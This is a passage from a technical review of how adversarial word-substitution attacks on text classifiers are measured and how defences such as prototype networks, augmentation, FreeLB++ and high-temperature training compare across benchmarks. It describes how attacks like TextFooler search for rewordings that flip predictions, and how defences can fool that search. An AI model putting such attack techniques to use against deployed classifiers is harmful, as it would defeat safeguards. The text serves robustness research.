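| AG News | RoBERTa | TextFooler | 25.53 (one run) | 44.61 | 56.32 | 51.32 |

In four of the eight rows for film reviews, the model with ADA does no better than the best undefended run. In a fifth, RoBERTa on SST-2 under TextFooler, it gets six more of the 1,821 sentences right. The other three show real but modest gains. On AG News, ADA adds about 19 points under either attack, which is hard to reconcile with calling it "ineffective". A fairer reading is that its benefit varies widely by data set and that a static test can't show where it helps.

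Scores in targeted evaluation also vary between seeds. In the undefended column, RoBERTa's accuracy on IMDB under PWWS was 15.98%, 27.46%, 17.21% and 28.07% in four runs. Researchers who train one undefended and one defended model could mistake a ten-point difference between seeds for the effect of the defence. Retraining with new seeds is therefore a useful control under both protocols. In a static test it shows how much accuracy a model gains just because the adversarial examples were generated against another model, and in a targeted test it shows how much scores vary by chance.

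AMDA passes this check, since both versions beat the best undefended run in every row, and both beat ADA. The most striking result is for RoBERTa on IMDB under TextFooler, where accuracy rose from 6.35% in the baseline run to 51.84% with TMix, while accuracy on unaltered reviews fell only from 97.54% to 97.13%. The number of reviews classified correctly under attack rose from 31 to 253. TMix without adversarial examples reached 21.11%, so neither mixup nor adversarial examples alone explain the result.

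That row is also the most favourable one. With BERT in place of RoBERTa, the same method on the same reviews raised accuracy from 1.64% to 4.51%, or from 8 reviews to 22. On AG News under PWWS, AMDA's lead over ADA is about three points on 760 texts, which is within sampling error. Si and colleagues added examples from PWWS or TextFooler to each model's training data and tested the model with the same attack, so the scores do not show how AMDA handles an attack it was not trained on. Like any after-attack score, 51.84% is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy.

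The word modification rates make the PWWS results harder to interpret. On IMDB, PWWS replaced 37.48% of the words on average against the undefended RoBERTa and 59.68% against RoBERTa with AMDA and TMix. Si and colleagues take the increase as further evidence of robustness, but in a 200-word review, 59.68% is about 119 replacements, and a text changed that much is probably no longer the same review. Xu and colleagues asked people to judge the output of three attacks and concluded that all three tended to achieve higher success rates by failing to preserve the original sentiment.

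A cap on the share of replaced words would make some of these successful attacks fail and so raise both models' scores. The increase would probably be larger for the model whose attacks needed more replacements, so AMDA's measured advantage depends on a limit that the experiment did not set. Replacement rates are lower under TextFooler, at 12.61% for the undefended RoBERTa and 16.62% with AMDA and TMix, which makes the rise to 51.84% easier to trust than the PWWS figures.

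Si and colleagues also varied when they produced the adversarial examples for training. Their standard method attacks a fully fine-tuned model once and adds the results to the training data. The alternative generates new examples in every training epoch (one pass through the data) by attacking the model in its current state. For RoBERTa on SST-2, switching to the alternative removed nearly all the benefit. Accuracy under PWWS fell from 36.74% to 28.45% with TMix and from 41.85% to 28.78% with SMix, close to the undefended baseline of 28.39%. Under TextFooler it fell from 13.78% to 6.26% with TMix and from 16.80% to 7.69% with SMix, against a baseline of 5.44%. Si and colleagues suspect that the early epochs caused this, because attacking a half-trained model produces examples that are too easy to be of much use later.

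## Prototype-based classifiers tested under both protocols

In the reseeding experiment, the static texts came from attacks on the undefended baseline, which put that baseline at a disadvantage. Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Text Classification*, avoided this problem by making their static texts from attacks on three outside models. They tested six other models on those texts, then ran new attacks on each of the six. They conclude that a prototype-based architecture makes a text classifier more robust under both protocols. Their figures support that conclusion much better for targeted attacks than for static ones, and the ranking of some pairs of models reverses when the protocol changes.

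A prototype-based network classifies a text by its distance from a small set of learned vectors, called prototypes. A language model, the backbone, turns the text into a vector. The network measures the distance from this vector to every prototype, and a final linear layer converts the distances into a score for each label. One of the test texts describes Saint Eigrad, a sixth-century Welsh saint. The two prototypes that counted most for it both stood for "Agent", the category that includes people, and the network labelled it correctly. After TextFooler changed "saint" to "street", two prototypes for places counted most, and the network labelled the text "Place". Sourati and colleagues expect prototypes to help because they act as centres of the classes, whereas an ordinary classifier only draws boundaries between classes, and noise can push a text across a boundary.

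### How they built the static set

The three backbones were the BART encoder, ELECTRA and BERT-Medium, a smaller version of BERT. Sourati and colleagues trained each one with prototypes and with an ordinary output layer, updating only the last layer of the backbone in both cases. The data sets were IMDB, AG News and DBPedia, which consists of short Wikipedia descriptions in nine categories. The five attacks were TextFooler, PWWS, TextBugger, BAE and DeepWordBug. BAE uses BERT to choose replacement or additional words that suit the context, and DeepWordBug misspells the most influential words.

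For the static test, they attacked BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT (a compressed BERT) and collected 800 successful adversarial examples per attack from each model. They kept an original text only if the attack had fooled all three models on it, so each contributed three altered versions, one per model. On DBPedia, 347 originals passed this filter under BAE. That makes 1,041 texts, which matches the paper's table of data set sizes. The paper's prose instead gives 1,401, the size of the PWWS set. The IMDB sets are harder to reconcile with the description, because 800 originals can yield at most 2,400 texts, but the PWWS set has 2,816 and the TextFooler set 2,880.

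The filter was meant to make the static set a fair test for models outside the original three. It is weaker than it sounds, because each victim only had to be fooled by its own version of the text. The filter therefore selects originals that are easy to attack, and the versions made from them may not transfer to other models at all. Keeping only versions that fooled all three victims would have selected examples that transfer.

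A comparison with unfiltered examples supports this reading. Yuan and colleagues found that 39.6% of the PWWS examples made against one BERT-family model on AG News also fooled another. On Sourati and colleagues' corresponding static set, the three models without prototypes misclassified 16.8% to 26.5% of the texts. The models and settings differ, but these results don't suggest that the filter produced unusually transferable examples.

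### Attack success for one protocol, accuracy for the other

Sourati and colleagues report targeted results as attack success rates and static results as accuracies. For BERT-Medium without prototypes on IMDB under TextFooler, the targeted attack success rate is 99.9% and the static accuracy is 85.9%. The difference between these two numbers is meaningless because they are different metrics.

The clean accuracies in the paper's appendix allow a rough conversion of attack success into after-attack accuracy. The conversion is rough because the clean accuracies may come from a different sample of texts. Each table cell gives the percentage for the model without prototypes, followed by the percentage for the model with prototypes.

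| Data set and attack | Backbone | Targeted: attack success | Targeted: after-attack accuracy (converted) | Static: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, TextFooler | BERT-Medium | 99.9, 79.8 | 0.1, 19.3 | 85.9, 86.5 |
| IMDB, TextFooler | BART | 100.0, 73.1 | 0.0, 26.2 | 87.6, 90.4 |
| AG News, TextFooler | BERT-Medium | 88.8, 70.5 | 10.4, 27.4 | 80.7, 84.3 |
| AG News, BAE | BERT-Medium | 17.0, 7.7 | 76.9, 85.7 | 47.8, 52.9 |
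| DBPedia, BAE | ELECTRA | 14.5, 7.8 | 77.5, 83.8 | 79.7, 78.7 |
| DBPedia, PWWS | ELECTRA | 45.6, 17.8 | 49.3, 74.7 | 80.9, 79.3 |

Even after the conversion, the last two columns cover different texts, because the static sets contain only successful attacks. That is why BERT-Medium on AG News under BAE scores lower on the static set (47.8%) than under direct attack (76.9%). BAE seldom succeeds, so the model still classifies most texts correctly under direct attack, and the static set leaves those texts out. The gap between the protocols would be interpretable if both scores covered the same original texts.

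Reporting each attack separately does not show how many predictions survive all of them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends taking the worst result over all attacks for each example, so that a model gets credit for a text only if it withstands every attack. Against BERT-Medium with prototypes on IMDB, the five attacks flip between 41.0% and 79.8% of the originally correct predictions. About 20% of those predictions survive all five if the weaker attacks flip only texts that the strongest one also flips, but possibly none survive if they flip different texts. Without prototypes, at most 0.1% survive. Against an attacker who tries all five methods, the benefit of prototypes is therefore between 0 and about 20 percentage points, though the guide notes that the worst single attack is often very close to the per-example result.

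Paraphrasing does little harm to accuracy when it isn't aimed at a particular classifier. Sourati and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 paraphrase texts from the three data sets without using any of the models to guide the changes. No model, with or without prototypes, lost more than 1.7 points of accuracy.

### Where the protocols disagree

Prototypes lowered the attack success rate in all 45 combinations of backbone, data set and attack, by 3.7 to 54.6 points. On the static sets, they raised accuracy in 42 of the 45 combinations, left it unchanged in one and lowered it in two. The largest gain in accuracy was 14.2 points.

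Both losses in static accuracy occur with ELECTRA on DBPedia, one under BAE and the other under PWWS. Under PWWS, prototypes cut the targeted attack success rate from 45.6% to 17.8%, but static accuracy fell from 80.9% to 79.3%. The two protocols therefore rank the models in opposite order, but the evidence for this reversal is weak. The static loss is about 22 of 1,401 texts, which were derived from only 467 originals, and it could be due to chance. The more important result is that targeted after-attack accuracy rose by roughly 25 points with no corresponding gain in static accuracy.

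The two backbones without prototypes show a clearer reversal. On unaltered DBPedia texts, BERT-Medium and ELECTRA are almost equally accurate, at 90.9% and 90.6%. Under targeted evaluation, BERT-Medium is more robust against all five attacks. TextBugger, for example, flips 22.0% of BERT-Medium's correct predictions and 42.3% of ELECTRA's. On the static sets, ELECTRA is more accurate for all five attacks, with 81.4% to BERT-Medium's 78.4% under TextBugger and 79.7% to 62.3% under BAE. The change of measure from attack success rate to after-attack accuracy can't explain the reversal, because both measures rank two models with the same clean accuracy in the same order.

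A likely reason is that BERT-Medium is more closely related to the victim models, which were BERT, a compressed BERT and a BERT variant. Sourati and colleagues chose BERT-Medium to avoid testing BERT on examples made against it, but it may still have a milder form of the disadvantage that Phang and colleagues found for models sharing a pretrained base. If so, the static comparison is fair between a backbone and its prototype version, but less fair between different backbones.

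The ranking of the attacks also changes between protocols. On AG News, BAE is the weakest of the five attacks against all six models under targeted evaluation, yet its static set produces the lowest accuracy for all six. TextFooler flips between 62.2% and 88.8% of the models' correct predictions in targeted attacks, but its static set is the easiest for all six. Sourati and colleagues remark that TextFooler and PWWS were the more effective attacks. This is broadly true of the targeted results but false of the static ones.

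Selection probably accounts for part of this. BAE fooled all three victim models on only 221 AG News originals, against 631 for TextFooler, and texts on which such a weak attack succeeds against all three are probably borderline cases for any classifier. Altered meaning may account for another part. Yuan and colleagues left BAE out of their study because it cannot guarantee that a substitute is a synonym, so the correct label of some BAE texts may have changed. Sourati and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.97 between original and altered texts, using a language model's text vectors, but even with an average that high, individual substitutions can change the meaning, as when a saint became a street.

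### Best settings and average settings

All the prototype scores so far come from the best settings found. Sourati and colleagues tried two distance measures, five prototype counts and three weights for each of three additional training objectives, a total of 270 combinations per backbone. They reported the combinations with the lowest attack success rate or the highest static accuracy. They did no comparable search for the models without prototypes. Picking the best of many scores favours the method with more settings to try, even if its average is no better.

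They also publish averages over all settings, and on these the two protocols give opposite results. Under targeted evaluation, the average prototype network still has a lower attack success rate than the ordinary model in 44 of 45 combinations and ties in the last. On the static sets, its accuracy is lower than the ordinary model's in 33 of 45, higher in 11, and tied in one. For BART on IMDB under TextFooler, adding prototypes improves the average attack success rate from 100% to 88.5% but reduces average static accuracy from 87.6% to 78.3%.

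Sourati and colleagues conclude that the robustness of prototype networks is sensitive to their settings. Using only two prototypes reduced it, as did training that pulled texts tightly around the prototypes, while the other settings mattered little. This sensitivity explains why the averages are worse than the best results, but not why prototype networks still have an advantage under only one of the protocols.

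The mismatch in measures could be responsible. Some settings probably produce networks that make many mistakes before any attack, which lower static accuracy but are not counted in the attack success rate. For BART on AG News under TextFooler, a slightly lower average clean accuracy for the prototype version would reverse the targeted result. The ordinary model has a clean accuracy of 93.8% and an attack success rate of 76.5%, so its after-attack accuracy is about 22.0%. The average success rate against the prototype version is 76.2%, so its after-attack accuracy would be lower than the ordinary model's if its average clean accuracy were below about 92.6%. The paper gives one clean accuracy per prototype model (93.5% here), not an average over settings.

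On IMDB, prototype models would keep their advantage under targeted attacks after any such correction, because TextFooler reduces the ordinary BART's accuracy to zero. The claim that prototypes make targeted attacks harder is therefore reasonably secure for long reviews. Prototypes help on static texts only with well-chosen settings.

### Augmentation had only the easier test

Sourati and colleagues also trained the ordinary models with adversarial data augmentation. On the static sets, these models beat the prototype networks in 32 of 45 combinations, often by a wide margin. BART's accuracy on DBPedia under PWWS was 58.4% without any defence, 65.7% with prototypes and 89.7% with augmentation. Sourati and colleagues conclude that extra data improves robustness more than the prototype architecture does, and recommend prototypes when efficiency is the priority.

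This conclusion rests on static results alone. The stated reason is that augmentation needs adversarial examples, and a set had already been compiled for the static setting. The training examples thus appear to come from the same attacks on the same three victims as the test texts. A model can benefit by learning the substitutions those attacks typically make against those victims, but a new attack on the augmented model would search for others. In the reseeding study, the benefit of augmentation under targeted attack ranged from nothing to about 19 points, depending on the data set. The ranking of augmentation above prototypes is therefore supported only for an attacker who can't query the deployed model.

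Augmentation wasn't always better, even on these terms. With ELECTRA on AG News, it did worse than prototypes under all five attacks and worse than the undefended model under three of them.

### The comparison with GPT-4o and Llama 3

Sourati and colleagues also used the static sets to compare the small fine-tuned classifiers with GPT-4o and Llama 3, two general-purpose language models from 2024. They gave these two models an instruction listing the possible labels but did not train them on the task. In each of 16 static conditions (the 15 described above and a set of 148 film-review sentences from Adversarial GLUE), at least one prototype network scored higher than both. They present this as evidence that prototype networks are more robust than much larger models.

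Prototypes explain little of the advantage over the two large models, since at least one fine-tuned model without prototypes also beat both of them in 14 of the 16 conditions. Much of the gap is present even on unaltered text. GPT-4o labels 71.4% of the original AG News items correctly, against 93.6% for ELECTRA with prototypes, probably because fine-tuning teaches a model the boundaries between categories in this data set, such as business and world news.

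GPT-4o does better on four of the five AG News attack sets than on the original test set, reaching 79.9% on the TextFooler texts. This may be because the static set was filtered to include only texts that three other models had labelled correctly before the attack, so it contains fewer ambiguous or mislabelled items than the full test set. *SoK* (2024), which sets out a framework for comparing attacks by what the attacker knows, warns that a raw success rate rewards attacks on models that already performed poorly. It proposes a score that uses the result on unaltered inputs as its baseline and is negative when an attack does less damage than leaving the inputs alone. Measured against GPT-4o's clean accuracy, those four attacks would have negative scores, while the TextFooler attack would have a positive score on ELECTRA with prototypes, whose accuracy drops from 93.6% to 89.0%.

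## Eleven defences under one set of attack rules

The static tests by Sourati and colleagues don't show how augmentation compares with other defences under targeted attacks. Li, Xu and colleagues made this comparison in TextDefender, a benchmark they presented at the EMNLP conference in 2021. They trained BERT with each of eleven defences, then ran TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack afresh on each model, using 1,000 test texts from AG News and 1,000 from IMDB.

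They also ran every attack under the same limits. Earlier papers on defences had differed in where the attack got its synonyms, how often it could query the model and how many words it could change, so their scores were not comparable, even where they all used targeted evaluation.

### Four limits on the attacks

- **Similarity.** The altered text must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.84 to the original, as measured by the Universal Sentence Encoder. Li, Xu and colleagues took this value from earlier work and did not tune it. Whether people agree that such texts keep their meaning is a separate question, which later experiments address.
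- **Substitutes per word.** The attack may consider at most 50. In trial attacks on AG News, accuracy fell as the list grew, but beyond 50 substitutes the further drop was minimal.
- **Share of words changed.** The attack may change at most 30% of the words on AG News and 10% on IMDB, limits chosen by the same kind of trial. This allows about 13 changes in an average news item of 44 words and about 21 in an average review of 208 words.
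- **Queries.** The attack may query the model at most 50 times the number of words in the text, because a greedy attack replaces each word at most once and has 50 substitutes to try. The cap is 2,200 queries for a 44-word text and 10,400 for a 208-word text.

The trials used to set the second and third limits were run on an undefended BERT. A defended model's accuracy might keep falling after the undefended model's has levelled off, because the attack needs more searching to find a substitute that works. If so, the limits favour the defences somewhat.

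The length of the substitute list can greatly affect accuracy under attack. *MaskPure* (2024), which presents a randomised defence, reprints TextFooler results for an existing defence, FreeLB, with two list lengths. With 12 substitutes instead of 50, FreeLB's accuracy under attack rises from 20.1% to 40.1% on AG News and from 7.3% to 30.2% on IMDB.

The query limit, by contrast, seldom stops a greedy attack. The highest average for any defence was 662 queries per text on AG News and 2,372 on IMDB, far below the caps for texts of average length. The limit mainly excludes attacks that search over combinations of substitutes, such as genetic algorithms, which performed poorly within the cap in preliminary runs. Li, Xu and colleagues consider massive querying unfair to defenders, since almost no model could withstand it. But a real attacker may be able to make more queries, and accuracy under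 attack could then be lower.

### No defence leads everywhere

The table gives clean accuracy and after-attack accuracy in per cent for the undefended model and six of the eleven defences. FreeLB is a form of gradient-based adversarial training, and FreeLB++ is the benchmark's own variant of it. SAFER and RanMASK use randomised smoothing, with 100 altered copies of each text on AG News and 16 on IMDB. SAFER replaces words with synonyms, while RanMASK blanks words out. The benchmark averages the copies' scores instead of counting their votes, because a vote count hides the score changes that guide an attack.

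| Defence | AG News: clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack | IMDB: clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (BERT) | 94.5 | 19.1 | 23.5 | 27.2 | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Augmentation | 94.4 | 38.6 | 43.3 | 42.9 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 16.1 | 7.4 |
| MixADA | 94.3 | 37.5 | 36.4 | 39.1 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 11.5 | 7.6 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 32.9 | 43.9 | 93.0 | 29.4 | 22.9 | 21.7 |
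| SAFER | 94.3 | 31.8 | 41.2 | 39.3 | 91.5 | 39.5 | 40.0 | 38.5 |
| RanMASK | 91.7 | 37.9 | 45.0 | 49.5 | 92.3 | 22.0 | 18.0 | 36.0 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 55.9 | 41.8 | 93.2 | 45.3 | 42.9 | 39.9 |

FreeLB++ has the highest after-attack accuracy in five of the six comparisons, but under BERT-Attack on AG News it ranks seventh of the eleven defences, behind ordinary FreeLB. Under BERT-Attack on IMDB, it leads SAFER by only 1.4 points, and the standard error of such a difference is about two points with 1,000 texts per model. Li, Xu and colleagues nevertheless write that FreeLB++ wins by a large margin on IMDB under all attacks.

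Below first place, the ranking depends heavily on the dataset. Under TextFooler, augmentation falls from second on AG News to joint last on IMDB, and RanMASK falls from third to seventh, while SAFER rises from joint fifth to second. A team choosing a defence for long reviews would therefore learn little from the AG News ranking, even though the attack, the base model and most of the limits are the same for both datasets.

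### A larger search region and a tuning advantage

For a text with word vectors X and correct label y, FreeLB looks for the disturbance δ that makes the loss largest, subject to a cap ε on the size of δ:

maximise L(f(X + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

It approaches this maximum in t steps. Each step moves δ by a distance α in the direction that increases the loss fastest, and if δ is then larger than ε, the procedure shrinks it back to the cap. The model then trains on the disturbed vectors. FreeLB usually uses a very small cap, such as 0.01, which FreeLB++ removes. The number of steps then limits how far the search can go, because each step adds at most α to the size of δ, for a total of at most about tα. Li, Xu and colleagues used 30 steps on AG News and 10 on IMDB.

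In a separate test on AG News, FreeLB's accuracy under TextFooler was 30.5% with a cap of 0.01, 36.1% with a cap of 0.1, and 45.8% with either a cap of 1 or no cap. Clean accuracy stayed between 94.9% and 95.5%. Under BERT-Attack, after-attack accuracy was 43.6% with the smallest cap and 42.5% with no cap, so loosening the cap did not help against every attack.

The suggested explanation is that a small region leaves the model unprepared for strong attacks, while too many steps produce disturbances that no longer resemble the original text. The best number of steps also depends on the goal. FreeLB++ had its highest clean accuracy at 5 steps and its highest accuracy under attack at 30.

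Removing the cap helped PGD-K, an older method of the same type, even more, raising its accuracy under TextFooler from 21.8% with a cap of 0.01 to 45.2%. In the main results, PGD-K is last on AG News under TextFooler with 24.8%, but 45.2% would have put it second. The rival defences used settings based on their original papers, and much of the earlier work on this kind of training aimed to improve accuracy on ordinary text rather than resist attacks. The ranking therefore partly reflects which defences had been tuned for word substitution.

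### MixADA's lead over plain augmentation disappears

In experiments by Si and colleagues, the mixup defence MixADA beat plain augmentation on AG News under TextFooler by about 12 points with TMix and 7 with SMix. In TextDefender, MixADA scores 37.5% for the same dataset and attack, and augmentation scores 38.6%. MixADA also trails by 6.9 and 3.8 points under the other two attacks on AG News. On IMDB, the two defences tie under TextFooler, MixADA trails by 4.6 points under TextBugger, and it leads by 0.2 points under BERT-Attack.

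Static evaluation can't explain the disagreement, because both studies attacked every model afresh. They differed in much else.

| | Si and colleagues | Li, Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | RoBERTa on AG News, both RoBERTa and BERT on IMDB | BERT |
| Attacks | PWWS and TextFooler | TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack |
| Cap on words changed | None reported | 30% on AG News, 10% on IMDB |
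| Texts attacked | 760 from AG News, 488 from IMDB | 1,000 from each |
| Version of MixADA | TMix and SMix, reported separately | One version, not specified |
| Settings | Searched for the amount of adversarial data and the mixup setting α | Based on the original paper |

The difference in base model can't fully explain why the two studies disagree, though it is an obvious possible cause on AG News. Si and colleagues also tested BERT on IMDB under TextFooler, the same model, data set and attack as the benchmark, and found that SMix beat augmentation by 14.4 points while TMix beat it by only 1.4. The two studies roughly agree on IMDB if the benchmark used TMix, but if it used SMix, the benchmark didn't reproduce the 14.4-point lead even with the same base model.

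The cap on changed words is a less likely cause, because it should have widened MixADA's lead. In the original BERT experiment on IMDB, TextFooler changed an average of 11.81% of the words against the augmented model, but 13.85% against SMix and 17.23% against TMix.

Tuning is a more plausible explanation. Si and colleagues found no consistent pattern in the best α across data sets, so the benchmark had no standard value to copy. Randomness in training may also have contributed, because undefended RoBERTa models on IMDB differed by more than ten points under PWWS between runs. Neither study varies these factors one at a time, so the cause remains unknown.

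### Should a defence know the attacker's synonyms?

SAFER and the two region-based defences, DNE and ASCC, all need a list of synonyms during training. SAFER draws its random replacements from the list, while DNE and ASCC use it to set the region they train on. In their original papers, these defences used the same list as the attacker. For their main results, Li, Xu and colleagues instead took the attacker's list from word vectors designed to place synonyms close together, and the defender's from GloVe, a general-purpose set of word vectors. They then repeated the AG News test with a shared list.

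| Defence | TextFooler: own list | TextFooler: attacker's list | TextBugger: own list | TextBugger: attacker's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 31.8 | 46.6 | 41.2 | 55.4 |
| DNE | 28.7 | 44.9 | 28.2 | 42.2 |
| ASCC | 28.2 | 39.0 | 37.0 | 44.2 |

Access to the list adds between 7.2 and 16.2 points. With it, SAFER overtakes augmentation under TextFooler and nearly equals FreeLB++ under TextBugger (55.4% against 55.9%).

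The argument against sharing the list is that a defender cannot control which words an attacker uses. Li, Xu and colleagues therefore recommend assuming in future papers that the list is secret. BERT-Attack strengthens their argument because it generates substitutes from context and has no fixed list to share. A defence whose score depends on knowing the list could also do much worse in use than in its paper if an attacker chose another thesaurus.

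The case for sharing the attack's substitution list with the defender is strongest for certified defences. SAFER's proof covers only substitutions from a stated list, so a test with other words does not check it. Worst-case accuracy is also defined only for a stated set of permitted rewordings. A practical argument is that the word vectors and dictionaries behind the common attacks are public, so a defender could train on several of them at once without having to guess which one the attacker will use.

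The experiment doesn't show how much accuracy a defence loses just from not knowing the attacker's list, because the two lists also differ in quality. GloVe places words close together when they occur in similar contexts, and these can include opposites such as "good" and "bad". Li, Xu and colleagues warn that neighbours in GloVe may not be synonyms. Some of the 14.8 points that SAFER gained under TextFooler may therefore come from having a better list rather than from having the attacker's list.

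About 70% of the words in the defender's list also had an entry in the attacker's, and for those words the attacker's list contained 73% of the defender's synonyms. The share of the attacker's substitutes that the defender had covered would be more useful, but the paper does not give it. SAFER's accuracy is 46.6% when its assumption about the attacker is right and 31.8% when the assumption is partly wrong, so a paper on a list-based defence can usefully report both scores.

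Keeping the attack's substitution list secret did not restrict every defence equally. Augmentation trains a model on an attack's output, which exposes it to many of the attack's substitutes even though the defender never receives the list. Li, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that augmentation requires knowing the specific attack in advance. Augmentation beat SAFER on AG News under TextFooler, 38.6% to 31.8%, but only augmentation had prior exposure to the attack.

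### FreeLB++ in later papers

In *DiffuseDef*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained FreeLB++ again and attacked it under TextDefender's limits, averaging over five random seeds. All six of their after-attack accuracies, for three attacks on two data sets, are within 3.3 points of the 2021 benchmark figures. On AG News under TextFooler, for example, they got 54.7%, compared with 51.5% in 2021.

The undefended BERT's accuracy varied more, at 10.2% in the same test and 19.1% in the benchmark. The apparent gain from FreeLB++ therefore grew from 32.4 to 44.5 points, although its own score changed little. Common limits make the scores of defences easier to compare across papers, but gains over a baseline still depend on how each team trained that baseline.

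Li, Zhou and colleagues propose a defence that adds random noise to the model's internal representation of a text, removes the noise with a trained layer, and averages ten such results. Combined with FreeLB++, it raised accuracy under TextFooler to 84.5% on AG News and 82.1% on IMDB. Part of this gain may come from randomness making the attack's search harder. Under T-PGD, a white-box attack, accuracy on AG News was 59.4% with the combined defence and only 19.6% with FreeLB++ alone. Training with FreeLB++ takes 10.5 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

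FreeLB++'s scores vary widely outside TextDefender's rules. *SemRoDe* (2024), which presents another training method, reports that BERT trained with FreeLB++ was 46.4% to 70.0% accurate on AG News and 4.4% to 35.0% accurate on SST-2, depending on which of four attacks was used.

Copying scores from one paper into another can therefore distort a comparison. For TextFooler with 50 substitutes on IMDB, *MaskPure* reports 7.3% for FreeLB and 45.3% for FreeLB++, a gap of 38.0 points. These two scores are not comparable, even though *MaskPure* states the number of substitutes. The FreeLB++ score matches TextDefender's, but TextDefender reported 29.4% for FreeLB, which makes the gap 15.9 points.

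### The 2025 benchmark and its new leader

In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, Wang and Lin (2025) argue that TextDefender covers too few data sets and no defences later than 2021. Their benchmark has six data sets: SST-2 and MR for sentiment, MRPC for recognising paraphrases, SciTail for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and SIQA and CSQA for multiple-choice questions that need common sense. The models are BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa (a later model of similar design) and BGE-M3, a larger model built to turn texts into vectors.

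They left out generative language models, saying these were less accurate on unaltered text. This was true of the two small models they ran, Phi-3 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. But they also quote 98% accuracy for ChatGPT on SST-2 when given five examples, compared with 95.22% for DeBERTa.

The attacks are again targeted, with TextFooler and TextBugger run against each model. Wang and Lin attacked every text in each test set instead of a sample. The test answers for SIQA and CSQA are not public, so other papers use the validation sets for those two. Wang and Lin used the TextAttack library's default attack settings instead of TextDefender's limits. They included only defences that need no synonym list and work with any model architecture, which rules out SAFER, DNE and ASCC. The benchmark also omits FreeLB++, RanMASK, augmentation and MixADA.

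The newer defences change how confident the model becomes in training. Label smoothing replaces a target of 100% for the correct label with a slightly lower one, and its adversarial version (ALS) gives the rest to labels in a way meant to counter attacks. High-temperature training, which the benchmark calls TTSO, divides the model's raw scores by a temperature T before converting them into probabilities:

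p(c) = exp(l_c / T) / Σ exp(l_i / T),

where l_c is the raw score for label c. A high T makes the probabilities more equal, so the model has to push its raw scores further apart to fit the training labels. Wang and Lin used T = 10. Their own variant, TTSO++, sets T = 10 + 0.5 H(p), where H(p) is the entropy of the prediction, a measure of its uncertainty.

The table shows BERT's after-attack accuracy in per cent, first under TextFooler and then under TextBugger.

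| Defence | SST-2 | MR | MRPC | SciTail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.59, 28.08 | 3.94, 22.80 | 2.32, 3.25 | 44.45, 32.22 |
| PGD | 8.73, 34.27 | 12.85, 35.46 | 9.86, 11.25 | 50.19, 32.69 |
| FreeLB | 8.57, 31.80 | 6.66, 28.71 | 11.48, 11.65 | 47.04, 32.60 |
| TAVAT | 10.71, 34.32 | 8.26, 30.11 | 8.70, 10.43 | 52.21, 30.48 |
| ALS | 15.54, 39.37 | 11.07, 33.77 | 5.97, 7.83 | 50.80, 33.44 |
| TTSO | 41.63, 50.85 | 35.27, 43.06 | 41.62, 39.71 | 52.02, 48.21 |
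| TTSO++ | 43.27, 53.27 | 38.09, 45.31 | 42.49, 40.92 | 54.47, 49.86 |

On the first three data sets, TTSO and TTSO++ do far better than the other defences. On SciTail under TextFooler the differences are much smaller, and TAVAT slightly beats TTSO. The differences are also small on the common-sense questions, where TTSO++ raised RoBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler from 57.98% to 63.01% on SIQA and from 48.24% to 50.89% on CSQA. TTSO added about 10% to RoBERTa's training time on SST-2, while FreeLB multiplied it by 2.6 and PGD by 6.3.

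TTSO++ beats TTSO in all 24 comparisons on these four data sets with BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, usually by one to three points. Wang and Lin credit the way it adapts the temperature to each text. But with two labels, entropy can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, so the temperature stays between 10 and 10.35. Such a small change seems unlikely to explain the gain by itself.

The large lead of both methods over the older defences needs a further check, because an overconfident model can disrupt an attack's search without being more robust. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), who proposed high-temperature training as a defence, urge researchers to correct for this effect in every evaluation. With the correction, high-temperature training raised DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler on the MR reviews from 18.79% to 26.83%. Wang and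 Lin, who describe no such correction, report a rise from 9.94% to 47.84%. The training settings differ, but the difference between gains of 38 and 8 points suggests that part of the larger gain may not be real robustness.

Only three defences, FreeLB, TAVAT and PGD, appear in both benchmarks, and their order changes. Under TextFooler in 2021, FreeLB was ahead of the other two on both data sets. In the 2025 results for BERT, it is behind them on SST-2, MR and SciTail, and ahead only on MRPC. The data sets and attack limits changed together, so it is unclear which of them changed the order.

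FreeLB++, the leading defence of 2021, has not been tested under the 2025 conditions, so the 2025 results do not show that it has lost its place. The 2025 version of FreeLB used a much smaller search. Wang and Lin ran it with TextDefender's default of 5 steps of 0.03, a starting disturbance of 0.05 and a cap of 1, so the disturbance can grow to about 0.20 at most and never reaches the cap. This is in effect FreeLB++ with 5 steps, whereas Nickeilf's code page for *DiffuseDef* trains FreeLB++ on AG News with 30.

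Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) report a similar gap in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*. They propose PURE, which removes the dominant direction from each text's word vectors, and they also attacked whole test sets with TextAttack's default settings. With BERT on SST-2 under TextFooler, PURE scored 30.37%, FreeLB 10.76%, SAFER 7.58% and the undefended model 6.32%. SAFER had ranked second on IMDB in 2021, but here it beat the undefended model by only 1.26 percentage points.

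PURE is the best defence in that comparison, but the comparison omits TTSO, which the same lead author had tested a few months earlier under nearly identical conditions. TTSO scored 41.63% on SST-2, and it was also ahead of PURE's later results on MR (35.27% to 25.89%) and MRPC (41.62% to 17.22%). It is unknown whether TTSO would stay ahead after a correction for overconfidence.

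## Defences that hide the signal an attack needs

TTSO's lead is in doubt because an attack run anew on each model may work better on some models than on others. Greedy attacks such as TextFooler use changes in the model's confidence to guide their search, so if a defence keeps that confidence from changing, the search can fail even though successful rewordings exist. After-attack accuracy then rises only because it has become a looser upper bound on worst-case accuracy.

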